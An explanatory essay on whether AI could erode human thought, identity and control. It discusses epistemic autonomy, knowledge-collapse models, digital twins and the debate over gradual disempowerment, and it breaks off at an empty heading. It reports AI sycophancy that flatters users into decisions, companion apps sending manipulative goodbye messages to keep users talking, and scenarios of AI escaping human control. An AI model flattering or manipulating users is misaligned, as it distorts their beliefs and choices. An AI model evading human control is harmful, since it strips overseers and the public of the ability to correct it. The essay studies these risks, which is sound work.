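# Whether AI could undermine or replace human thought, identity and control, and how global governance has taken up the concern

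## What the concern is: thought, identity and control

People who rely on artificial intelligence (AI) may come to reason less for themselves, lose some of their sense of who they are, and have less say over their own lives and their societies. A person can lose one of the three (thought, identity or control) while keeping the others, though writers often treat these losses as one danger. Philosophers and engineers raised parts of the concern long before present-day AI, and the United Nations has now taken it up.

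Chatbots and AI agents are the systems that matter most to this concern. A chatbot, or conversational AI system, replies to messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. An AI agent also carries out tasks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel, 2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, defines an agent as a computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals, using the tools it has. Those tools can include a web browser, other software or a whole computer.

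Suppose Dana is unhappy at work. One evening she describes her situation to a chatbot and asks whether she should leave. Over the next hour, it replies with growing firmness that her manager is pushing her out and that she deserves better. She decides to leave, then tells an AI agent with access to her email to write and send her resignation. Dana typed every message voluntarily, and leaving may well be the right choice, but something may still have gone wrong by the time the letter arrives.

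Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026, though adoption in poorer countries lags far behind. ChatGPT, the chatbot that began the present wave, appeared only in late 2022. The internet reached a billion users about 15 years after the World Wide Web began.

At that scale even rare harms add up. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the team work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used a language model to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations on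 relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. The ratings cover what a conversation could lead to, so they don't show how many people were harmed.

### Older versions of the worry

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, in the translation at the Perseus Digital Library, the god Theuth offers the Egyptian king Thamus the invention of letters as an elixir of memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who trust in writing will stop practising their memory and will gain only the appearance of wisdom. Socrates adds that written words cannot answer questions. A chatbot can answer questions, so only Thamus's objection still applies to it. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that parodied a psychotherapist by turning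 users' statements back into questions. *The Limits of Computation* recounts that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, perhaps even correct ones, but held that people ought not to give them such tasks. Just Tech's short account of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes his distinction between deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, and choosing, which takes judgement. On that view, a program could calculate Dana's notice period, but choosing whether to resign would take judgement.

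The worry about control has a separate history. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, wrote about programs that learned to beat their own programmers at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so their criticism comes too late. In that case, he argued, people need to be sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want. His example was a program that runs a bottle factory for maximum output and bankrupts the owner by making more bottles than can be sold. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), examined the work of people who supervise automatic systems in process plants and aircraft. It pointed out that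 automation takes away the easy parts of the operator's job and leaves the hard ones. The operator must step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than average, after months without practice.

### Thought

"Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge and belief. Matheson and Lougheed describe a strict and a looser version of epistemic autonomy in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the subject. On the strict version, which the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker describes in order to reject it, autonomous thinkers take nobody's word for anything. Hardly anyone could live that way, and the philosopher John Hardwig remarked that trying to would leave him with crude, untested and therefore irrational beliefs. On Thomas Scanlon's looser version, an autonomous person may rely on other people's judgement, but must have independent reasons for thinking it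 likely to be correct and must weigh it against contrary evidence. Epistemic autonomy in this looser sense is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs by their own reasoning, including a reasoned choice of whom to trust. *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* compares such a person to a good executive, who delegates when appropriate and still does some of the work.

So Dana gives up nothing just by asking. If she wants to know how much notice her contract requires, the chatbot's answer may well be right, and she can check it against the contract. Whether her manager wants her gone is a harder question, because the chatbot has only her side of the story. What she wants from her working life is harder still. Matheson and Lougheed note that many philosophers see nothing odd in deferring to an archaeologist about the age of a pot, but find something wrong with adopting moral convictions on someone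 else's word.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task, such as remembering, calculating or judging, to something outside one's head. People do it all the time with notebooks and calculators. *Position* (2026) argues that a chatbot can take over more. A search engine returns competing sources, and the user has to compare them and decide which to believe. A chatbot finds, filters, weighs and explains in one reply, so a user who treats it as an oracle also offloads the choice of whom to trust. Under Scanlon's version, a person may not give that choice away.

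*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and holds that a language model has no internal means of forming, holding or revising beliefs, so it gives plausible answers in place of evaluated ones. This claim is harder to defend for systems that can search for evidence and run code to check a result. The worry about Dana applies even if the model behind the chatbot weighs evidence well, because its reply may not show her what it left out, and the UN Panel observes that users often take confident wording as a sign of reliability.

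Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user regardless of accuracy, makes Dana's position worse. It comes partly from how companies train these systems. People compare replies and mark the ones they prefer, and developers then adjust the model to produce more replies like those. Since people tend to like agreement, this process can reward it. In the conversations where Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism, and the most common subject was what was going on in someone else's mind. Dana came with a suspicion of this kind about her manager's motives, and she could easily mistake the system's agreement for an independent opinion.

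### Identity

Philosophers use "personal identity" for at least two questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes. The persistence question is what makes a person now and a child in an old photograph the same being. Chatbots don't threaten this kind of identity, since Dana is still the same person after her resignation, however much she regrets it. The characterization question is "Who am I?" The answer is the set of properties that a person takes to define them, which can change over a lifetime and can be mistaken. For example, a man who believes that he is Napoleon may consider being an emperor central to who he is.

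The concern about AI relates to this second kind of identity, especially narrative identity, which is a person's understanding of who they are, built from the story they tell of their own life and values. (Schechtman (2011), in *Personal identity*, describes stronger views, on which the unity of a person's life is itself the unity of a narrative.) People build such stories around events like leaving a job. Dana may later say that she left because she would not put up with unfair treatment. But if she adopted that reason because the chatbot kept supplying it, and until then she had cared about security for her family, the decision may come to feel like it wasn't hers.

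Sharma and colleagues describe users who sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted them as inauthentic, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their scale of attachment ends with users who no longer know who they are without the chatbot. Their evidence on values is weaker than their evidence on beliefs. They found signs of users acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, but no case of a user visibly adopting a value judgement at odds with their own. A transcript would rarely show such a change, so this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Friends, books and arguments also change what people value, and most of us don't count that as losing ourselves. Anyone who says a chatbot did something worse to Dana has to explain which influences leave a person's values their own.

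### Control

The concern about control covers three things, the first of which is control over one's own life. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, held that autonomous people determine the course of their own lives, free from coercion and manipulation. A chatbot that flatters someone into quitting their job has not coerced them, but whether it has manipulated them depends partly on whether manipulation requires intent.

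The second object of control is the machine. Human oversight means that a person can monitor an AI system, overrule it and stop it. When Dana tells the agent to send her resignation, the agent has to choose details she never mentioned, such as the leaving date, the tone and who gets a copy. It might send the letter a week before she qualifies for a bonus. It would then have done what she asked but not what she wanted, much like Wiener's bottle factory, and she could not unsend the email.

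She could ask to approve the draft first, but if the agent's last two hundred emails were fine, she will probably skim this one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, and a good record can strengthen it. Bainbridge wrote that operators do not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. She also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. A person can therefore approve something without really checking it, which is why lawyers and military planners speak of *meaningful* human control, where the person understands the system, can influence it and answers for what it does.

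AI safety researchers speak of "loss of control" when an AI system acts on its own and people have no dependable way to steer it, limit it or shut it down. None of this has reached that point yet. Dana's agent embarrassed her, but she can still switch it off. The UN Panel takes the possibility of such a loss seriously because, in its view, reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not yet exist.

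The third object is a society, and the concern is whether its members can still collectively steer its economy, culture and government. Dana's resignation matters here only as one of a great many.

### Undermining and replacing

People often confuse the claim that AI undermines human abilities, making people worse at judging, remembering or deciding, with the claim that it replaces people in using those abilities. Dana might be as capable as ever of weighing up a job and writing a letter, yet have done neither on this occasion. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a particular situation, so it can occur even when the person's underlying abilities stay intact.

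Deskilling, the loss of an ability because a machine now does the task, can also occur without disempowering anyone. People who can no longer navigate by the stars manage well with satellite navigation. According to Sharma and colleagues, deskilling disempowers people only when they needed the lost skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Writing a formal letter probably isn't such a skill, but working out whether a boss is hostile or merely busy probably is.

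The two claims need different evidence. To test whether AI has undermined Dana's judgement, researchers could take the chatbot away and see how well she manages, preferably compared with people who never used one. To test whether AI has replaced her judgement, they would need to find out who made the decision and whether Dana could have stopped it. The remedies also differ, because practice can rebuild a skill but does not give anyone back a role in making decisions.

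Replacing human thought with AI can undermine it over time. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on supervisors who had gained their skills by running the plants by hand, and that later generations would have no chance to acquire those skills. If the same happens with judgement, a society that hands decisions to AI for good reasons may later have few people who could resume making them.

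Weizenbaum thought it was wrong to let a computer choose, even if people got no worse at choosing and the computer chose well. Studies that find no loss of skill will therefore not reassure people who share his view, though people who care only about outcomes will wonder what is left to object to.

### Harm to a person and harm to a society

Dana may be the only person harmed. If the chatbot misled her about her manager, she loses a job, but everyone else can reason as well as before. Other harms appear only in the aggregate. Suppose a million employees ask the same model whether to leave their jobs, and its answers lean very slightly towards leaving. Each employee gets decent advice, and nobody could detect the lean from a single conversation, but its effect would still show up in the labour market.

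Dellsén observes in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves* that for almost any important question, somebody nearby is at least as well placed to answer it, so it is hard to see what people gain for themselves by working it out alone. Dellsén's answer is that the benefit goes to the group. One possible reason is that people who reason separately tend to make different mistakes and can catch one another's, which is harder when they all take the same mistake from one source. If that is right, a person who hands their thinking to a good chatbot could be better off and leave everyone else slightly worse off. Homogenisation is the possible narrowing of what people write, think or value when many use the same systems. The UN Panel uses the term epistemic erosion for the gradual weakening of a society's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood.

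The same gap between the person and the group applies to control. *Who's in Charge?* takes up an argument by Kulveit and colleagues (2025) about gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the roles that gave people that influence. Dana's employer might give her old job to an AI system, and she might be content in a better one, with her judgement as sharp as before. But an employer that needs fewer people has less reason to care what they want. If most employers, and eventually governments, reach that position, people could lose influence over institutions even if no individual has become less able to think.

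## The case that AI weakens independent thought and the sense of self

People who fear for independent thought usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. People keep good judgement about a subject only by exercising it.
2. AI removes many of the occasions for exercising it.
3. People without judgement about a subject cannot tell when an AI system is wrong about it.
4. So people who rely on AI will find it hard to stop, because they can't see when they ought to.

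Suppose Dana starts a new job and asks a chatbot what every awkward email from a colleague means. After a year she is worse at reading colleagues. When the chatbot then mistakes a joke for an insult, she doesn't notice, so she sees no reason to go back to interpreting emails herself.

The first two premises are empirical. Bainbridge's plant operators illustrate the first, but skills fade at very different speeds, and Dana still deals with her colleagues in person all day. The second depends on how people use the system. If Dana wrote down her own reading of each email before asking, she might get more practice than she used to. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models this mathematically. In its model, a user's ability to adapt grows more slowly when AI replaces their own exploration and faster when AI adds to it. A user whose exploration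 is replaced may still finish today's tasks sooner, so good results on those tasks are poor evidence of how they would cope with an unfamiliar problem.

The third premise holds only where mistakes stay hidden and no independent check is available. It may look like a conceptual truth, since nobody can recognise an answer as wrong without some standard besides the answer itself, but that standard needn't be expertise. A driver who could never calculate the load on a bridge can see that it has collapsed. People can also ask someone who has kept their judgement, or look up how often the system has been wrong before. The premise still applies to many cases, including most of what Dana asks about.

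Even if all three premises hold, reliance isn't necessarily hard to reverse, because people can relearn things. *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) describes how reliance might reinforce itself among students. Students who hand over their work to AI make less effort and mistake a fluent answer for their own understanding. They then trust AI too much and lose confidence in themselves, so they rely on it more. Some of the evidence for these links is only correlational, and students who lack confidence may simply turn to AI more. The paper also notes that tutoring systems designed to make students reason can improve learning.

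### Trusting experts and trusting AI

An obvious objection is that people have always relied on experts. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that everyone depends on scientists, journalists and others who know more. Most patients can't check their cardiologist's reasoning, and we don't usually think that relying on it has made them less able to think for themselves. If an AI system is more reliable than the cardiologist, deferring to it ought to be better still.

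The philosopher Linda Zagzebski has defended this kind of deference in detail. We can't check our own faculties without using them, so we have to trust them, and she argues that this commits us to trusting other people too. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), she explains that the only test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection, which means using one's faculties as well as one can to get at the truth. If a person concludes through such reflection that somebody else is more likely to be right about a question, the other person's word replaces their own reasons on that question.

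Philosophers call this preemption. In the version that *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) sets out and criticises, the authority's belief replaces all of a person's earlier reasons on the matter. There is a good argument for deferring this completely. Suppose a forecaster is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time. If you override the forecast whenever your hunch feels strong, you will probably be right less often than if you always followed it. On Zagzebski's account, the replaced reasons still support other beliefs.

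So a person can defer to an authority and remain autonomous, because they chose that authority through their own reflection. This reasoning does not obviously exclude machines. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems qualify as epistemic authorities, but argues that the standard objections to preemption are stronger in their case.

One reason is opacity. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained output gets no other reasoning to replace it. Lange holds that AI systems also lack the signs of failure that lay people can notice in human experts, such as hesitating, contradicting themselves or breaking the rules of their field. That is too strong for current chatbots, which give reasons and can express doubt, but these signs are less informative than they would be in a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon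 and colleagues, 2026) points out that the steps a chatbot writes out may not describe the computation that produced its answer. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) adds that a chatbot's expressions of confidence may reflect consistency and sycophancy more than accuracy. However, it may be easier to justify trusting a diagnostic system with a published error rate than a doctor whose error rate nobody has measured.

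A bigger difference is that there are few suppliers. Lange's own proposal is that users should treat an AI system's output as a weighty reason alongside their other reasons. They should defer by default, but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- The system shows systematic bias or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable authority disagrees.
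- The user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

The third check works only if the other authority is independent. A patient who doubts her cardiologist can see another one, but this helps less if both doctors consult the same model. Zagzebski makes a related point about communities, whose biases usually come to light through the responses of outsiders. If insiders and outsiders all ask the same few models, the outsiders' responses are less independent. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a mathematical model, where replacing specialised local sources with one global AI system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

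Because of this concentration, millions of users can also receive the same error at once, whereas a cardiologist's mistaken belief mostly affects her own patients. But a developer can correct a model for everyone at once, and there is no equivalent way to correct cardiologists.

Whoever runs the model can also influence its answers. Freire and colleagues note that providers know far more than users about a system's limits, its use of data and its commercial purpose. They describe an audit by De Freitas and colleagues, which found that some companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with manipulative messages to keep them talking. One app, Flourish, did not do this, so it is a design choice. Human experts also have conflicts of interest, but these vary from expert to expert, and experts mostly act separately. A company, or a government with power over it, could deliberately bias millions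 of a model's answers by an amount too small for any one user to notice.

I think the objection from expertise does defeat the claim that relying on AI is *in itself* a loss of independence.

It does not refute the third premise, because both Zagzebski and Lange leave the user to judge whom to trust and when to hold back, and that judgement needs practice like any other.

### Knowledge collapse

The argument from practice also applies to a whole society, which could lose knowledge even if every member uses AI sensibly. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this economically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms. The effort of learning produces both. A doctor who puzzles over a hard case helps her patient and also adds a little to what other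 doctors know, but she is rewarded only for helping the patient.

AI in the basic model gives accurate advice about the particular case and adds nothing to general knowledge. Since the advice does part of their work, people make less effort. They are better off for it at the time, but they contribute less to the common stock, which goes out of date as the world changes. The model also assumes that people are identical, that each lives for one period, and that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. The stock changes according to this rule:

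1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

X is the current stock of general knowledge, and X′ is next period's stock. e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields. Σ² is how much the world changes in a period. If nobody makes an effort, X shrinks every period. Effort falls as AI becomes more accurate. It also falls as X falls, because working out the details of a case is less useful to someone who lacks the background.

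The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. If a 1% fall in the reward makes them cut effort by more than 4%, there is a tipping point. A society that starts above it keeps a large stock of general knowledge, while one that starts below it loses knowledge until almost none is left. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a critical accuracy the stock falls to zero in every society. People then have excellent advice about their own circumstances but no general knowledge with which to use it.

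An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen, using a simpler rule similar to one in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026). Suppose a profession has 100 units of general knowledge and loses 10% of its stock every year, and ordinary members stop contributing once the stock falls below 60.

| Illustrative case | Units added each year | Where the stock ends up |
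|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 100 |
| Fairly accurate AI | 7 | 70 |
| More accurate AI | 5, then 0 once the stock is below 60 | 0 |
| More accurate AI, plus specialists who always add 2 | 7 | 70 |

If the more accurate AI arrives when the stock is 70, the stock drops below 60 in the seventh year. Going back to the older AI after that would not help, because people would already have stopped contributing. Hiring specialists then would only bring the stock to 20.

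Kallel and El Louadi emphasise that collapse depends on how people adjust their effort, which nobody has measured. This is true of the tipping point. When people respond less sharply, the decline is gradual, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that more accurate AI still reduces the stock and that welfare still falls towards zero as accuracy increases without limit.

Changing the other assumptions makes more difference. The weakest is that AI adds no general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures any biologist can use. AI systems also produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check. When Acemoglu and colleagues add a steady flow of such knowledge, the stock no longer falls to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it. If the flow were large enough, it could make up for the lost human effort. The model does not address whether people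 could still judge that knowledge for themselves.

AI might also help people pool what they know. In the model, this prevents the decline only if pooling grows exponentially with accuracy, and the more readily people cut their effort, the faster pooling has to grow. People might spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi say that if people did this systematically, the mechanism would fail outright.

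Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother* objects that the model leaves out people whose main work is looking after knowledge. In human evolution, grandmothers passed on what they knew even though doing so could not gain them more children of their own. Senior doctors and teachers do something similar, and better AI advice does not remove their reasons for doing it. A few such people can prevent a collapse, as the last row of the table shows. But today's senior doctors learned by working through cases as juniors. If AI takes over those cases, Bainbridge's worry about later generations of plant supervisors applies to doctors too.

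Some evidence supports the first step of the mechanism. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms. Kallel and El Louadi, who report this finding, add that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and internal wikis. Nobody has observed the whole loop, in which thinner public knowledge makes AI advice worse. The model is a good reason to look for that loop, but it isn't a forecast.

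Because of the tipping point, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest suspending AI advice until the stock of knowledge recovers, then permanently capping the accuracy of that advice. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no developer has an incentive to make its own product worse. They prefer better sharing of human knowledge, which raises welfare in the model at any level of AI accuracy.

### Whose values, and whose story

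A person could keep all their knowledge and still lose hold of who they are, for example by acting on desires that aren't really their own. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a test for this in 1971, based on the fact that people have desires about which of their desires should move them. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving, so when he takes it, he is in a sense acting against his own will. On this view, a desire is fully a person's own when they endorse it on reflection. A chatbot works against a user in this sense if it keeps her talking past midnight when she wishes she wanted to sleep.

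Her resignation is harder to classify. The chatbot encouraged her wish to leave and told her it showed self-respect, so she endorsed the wish, and it passes Frankfurt's test. The philosopher John Christman proposed also considering the desire's history, and whether the person would have resisted the way it developed had they paid attention to it. Dana might be content to learn that a friend had talked her into leaving, but not that a system trained on what people like to hear had kept agreeing with her. Christman's test seems the best way to tell a chatbot's influence from a friend's. It also implies that someone who understands how chatbots work and still welcomes their influence has lost nothing.

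Marya Schechtman's account of narrative identity sets two conditions on a person's life story. The person must be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it must fit the facts, including basic ones that other people can see. A chatbot can help with both, for instance by pointing out a contradiction. But if someone can only repeat a chatbot's explanation of why she left her job, she doesn't meet the first condition very well. If the explanation rests on a misreading of her manager, she has trouble meeting the second.

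*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct threat. A cognitive digital twin is a computer model of how a particular person thinks, which others use to predict that person's reactions or to act in that person's name. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a clinic builds a twin of Diego, a patient with depression, from his therapy transcripts, sleep data and other records. Diego says that involving his family would harm him, but the twin predicts that it wouldn't. His therapist may see his disagreement as a symptom that the twin predicted, in which case nothing Diego says can count against the twin. Bonagiri and colleagues call this an epistemic authority shift, in which authority about what a person thinks or wants moves from the person to the model.

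The twin could mislead even when its predictions are accurate. It might correctly predict that Diego will miss appointments but attribute this to low motivation when he actually lacks transport. If Diego accepts the explanation, a false trait becomes part of how he understands himself. Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Clinicians who expect him to drop out may treat him more cautiously, lose his trust and drive him away.

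People are often wrong about themselves, though, and a spouse or a good therapist may predict their behaviour better than they can. If the twin is better at predicting whether Diego will take his medication, Zagzebski's account gives him a reason to believe it. But when he says he doesn't want his family involved, he is also making a decision, and even a perfect forecast that he would change his mind would not be consent. Zagzebski also separates reasons that anyone can examine from first-person reasons, such as Diego's own fear, and holds that the two cannot simply be added together. The twin can supply only the first kind. Greater accuracy can therefore justify giving the twin more authority over predictions about Diego, but not over his decisions.

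In Bonagiri and colleagues' other case, a designer named Maya has a twin that answers emails in her name. It has learned from messages she wrote under pressure at work, so it softens objections that she would have stated bluntly. Her colleagues come to think of her as accommodating, and the twin's emails may become training data for its next version. On Schechtman's view, what others can see constrains the story Maya can tell about herself, and the twin now produces part of what they see. Both cases are invented, so they show how the shift could happen but not how often it does.

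### Do false beliefs about chatbots reduce autonomy?

Marchegiani (2025) gives a more compact argument about autonomy, which Freire and colleagues restate. In simplified form:

1. Conversations with chatbots are likely to give users false beliefs that chatbots have certain human-like attributes.
2. These false beliefs undermine the users' autonomy.
3. So conversations with chatbots are likely to undermine users' autonomy.

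The first premise is empirical, and whether it is true depends on which attribute users ascribe to the chatbot. Freire and colleagues report that many users attribute some degree of consciousness to language models, and that frequent users do so more. Most philosophers would say this belief is false of current systems. But the belief that a chatbot remembers last week's conversation may be true. The premise is most plausible for beliefs that the chatbot cares about the user or understands them as a friend would.

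The second premise is too broad. Someone who hurries to a shop at five because they wrongly believe it closes at six has not lost any autonomy worth worrying about. Marchegiani's narrower explanation is that people who take a chatbot for something like a person apply the norms of human relationships to it, and then act in ways that no longer match their own intentions. Suppose Dana wants an early night but stays up because she thinks the chatbot would be lonely. She gives up something she wants to meet an obligation that doesn't exist. Some users of the companion app Replika have described putting its supposed needs before their own.

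Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, whose study Freire and colleagues describe, found that people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice. People who attributed more feelings to it were slightly less likely to, and belief in its consciousness had no positive association with taking advice. The study doesn't establish causation, but it suggests that people follow chatbots' advice because they think the chatbots are competent. That belief is often correct, and when it is, following the advice can be fully autonomous.

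The argument therefore applies only when a user acts out of loyalty, guilt or gratitude towards something they wrongly believe can care about them, though its conclusion covers more cases. It also misses some cases that should worry its supporters. Marchegiani's earlier essay for Practical Ethics dealt with chatbots that don't disclose what they are, and disclosure is the natural remedy if false belief is the problem. But Freire and colleagues think people may respond to a chatbot as if it had a mind even when they know it is a machine, so Dana could believe the notice and still feel too guilty to log off.

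## The case that humanity could lose control, gradually or suddenly

Humanity could lose control even if AI never weakened anybody's judgement. Researchers describe a gradual loss, in which institutions stop needing people and then stop serving them, and a sudden one, in which an AI agent pursues a goal its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it.

### Institutions that no longer need people

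In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because the systems depend on human work and thought. A hospital that mistreats its nurses loses them, and a dictator who wants to clear a square of protesters needs soldiers willing to do it. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society.

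If machines can do the work of nurses and soldiers, hospital managers and dictators no longer have to worry about nurses or soldiers walking out. People might keep the right to vote, but a government that needs nothing else from its voters has less reason to respect the result. Some institutions also already profit from harming people, for example by selling addictive products, and AI may be better at this than human managers.

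Taxation shows how the incentives could change. In an invented example, a government raises $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from taxes on wages. If everyone stops work for a month, it loses nearly $6 billion. It also gains by looking after people. If $1 billion spent on schools eventually adds $4 billion to wages, the government gets $1.2 billion back at a tax rate of 30%. It therefore has a financial reason to fund schools even if it doesn't care about children's welfare.

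Now suppose AI does most of the work. The government's revenue has doubled to $200 billion, but only $10 billion of it comes from wages, so a month's general strike costs it less than $1 billion. The same spending on schools adds only $0.5 billion to wages and returns $0.15 billion in revenue, while a new data centre earns more than it costs. The government can easily afford the schools but no longer has a financial reason to build them. A rival country that spends the money on data centres will grow faster.

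Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil or other natural resources and depend less on taxing their citizens. Norway is an obvious exception to the idea that such states neglect their people, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs its people to work. The comparison is limited because no state has yet been able to do without human labour altogether.

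David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a historical version of the argument in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. Wiblin countered that people without jobs would have more time to protest than ever, and AI to help them do it. Duvenaud replied that this is why governments would crack down. In his view, a state can tolerate people blocking roads while most of them have jobs to go to, but not when a third of the population is free to join in. The state would also no longer need to let people move freely to get to work.

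The economy and culture could drift in the same way. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend, and as wages shrink, companies could sell more to one another and less to the public. Culture has also depended on people, so a belief that stopped its followers from working or eating would tend to die out with them. Such a belief could survive if AI systems wrote most of what people read and machines did the farming.

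These losses could reinforce one another. A company that grows rich from automation can lobby for laws that make it richer. People who have lost their wages have less money to campaign against those laws, and if the same company's AI supplies most of their news, they may see no reason to. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that fixing one system can shift the burden to another. If the state replaces lost wages with a monthly payment to everyone, people rely for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

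### Who would own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest reply to the paper, finds its economic argument unconvincing because people will own the AI systems. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to their owners. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to almost nothing, because companies can quickly build more computers to run more AI. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. The essay accepts that economic power would become very concentrated, since only a small fraction of people own much capital, but argues that humans would still hold it.

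Jan Kulveit responded that property rights and taxes both need a state to enforce them, so this defence relies even more heavily on the state. The critic answered that property already depends on the state completely. That is true, but losing property would matter more if people no longer earned wages. A worker whose savings disappear can earn more money, while someone who lives entirely on investments or state payments can't.

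Kulveit also doubts that people who own something on paper will control it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Duvenaud likewise cites the monarchy, along with the English aristocrats who owned the land but largely missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution.

Another participant in the discussion objected that English kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne to a rival who accepted limits on royal power. That history looks at least as much like a violent takeover as a gradual one. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep collecting a small share of the wealth forever. He claims that they would be very vulnerable, which is easier to defend.

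### Could people use AI to protect themselves?

A president with a truthful and very capable AI adviser would presumably learn from it if current policy were going to leave them without power, and would have every reason to listen. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that only a few countries and companies would need to agree, and that AI could help them do so. Ordinary people could each have an AI system that represents their political interests, similar to the "AI delegates" that Kulveit and colleagues recommend.

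The dispute is partly about whom the most important AI systems would serve. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the state as an institution, so that officials end up approving decisions they had no real part in making. If it served the president personally, the country would be on its way to a dictatorship. The critic asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official goals, which include protecting its people. This is a fair question, though states have often interpreted those goals to suit whoever had power over them.

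A leader might also understand the warning and carry on anyway. One of the paper's co-authors imagined a ruler who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Rivals who cared more about the distant future would then have to make similar bargains or lose their power sooner.

The critic worked out the most convincing version of the scenario and found it more plausible than expected. In it, people prefer AI that flatters them and their politics, companies sell what people prefer, and the minority who listen to truthful AI can't persuade anyone else. The critic still thinks this is unlikely, because companies would want truthful AI for their own use, and AI that learns to be truthful where people can check its answers may be truthful elsewhere too.

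### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

AI researchers call a system aligned if it does what the people responsible for it want, though they disagree about what this requires. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the convincing scenarios in which humanity gradually loses control either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few humans with most of the power. The essay's guess is that a world in which everybody loses power even though AI is aligned is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. According to the essay, there is no apparent reason why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost everything.

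Kulveit replied that states and large corporations don't work like that, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. He also holds that gradual disempowerment could happen even with AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, which is roughly what many people mean by alignment.

The critic is right about the most extreme conclusion. A state may well neglect people it doesn't need, but that is no reason to expect it to neglect the people who command its AI. Their downfall would need another cause, such as runaway competition or institutions that nobody can redirect, and Kulveit and colleagues have said less about how that would happen.

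For most people, it may not matter much whether power passes to AI or to the few people who own it. Someone whose vote and labour have both become worthless has lost her influence either way. The difference matters more when choosing a remedy, because spreading the ownership of AI would help against concentrated human power but would do little about AI that doesn't follow its owners' instructions.

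### Resistance, and time to respond

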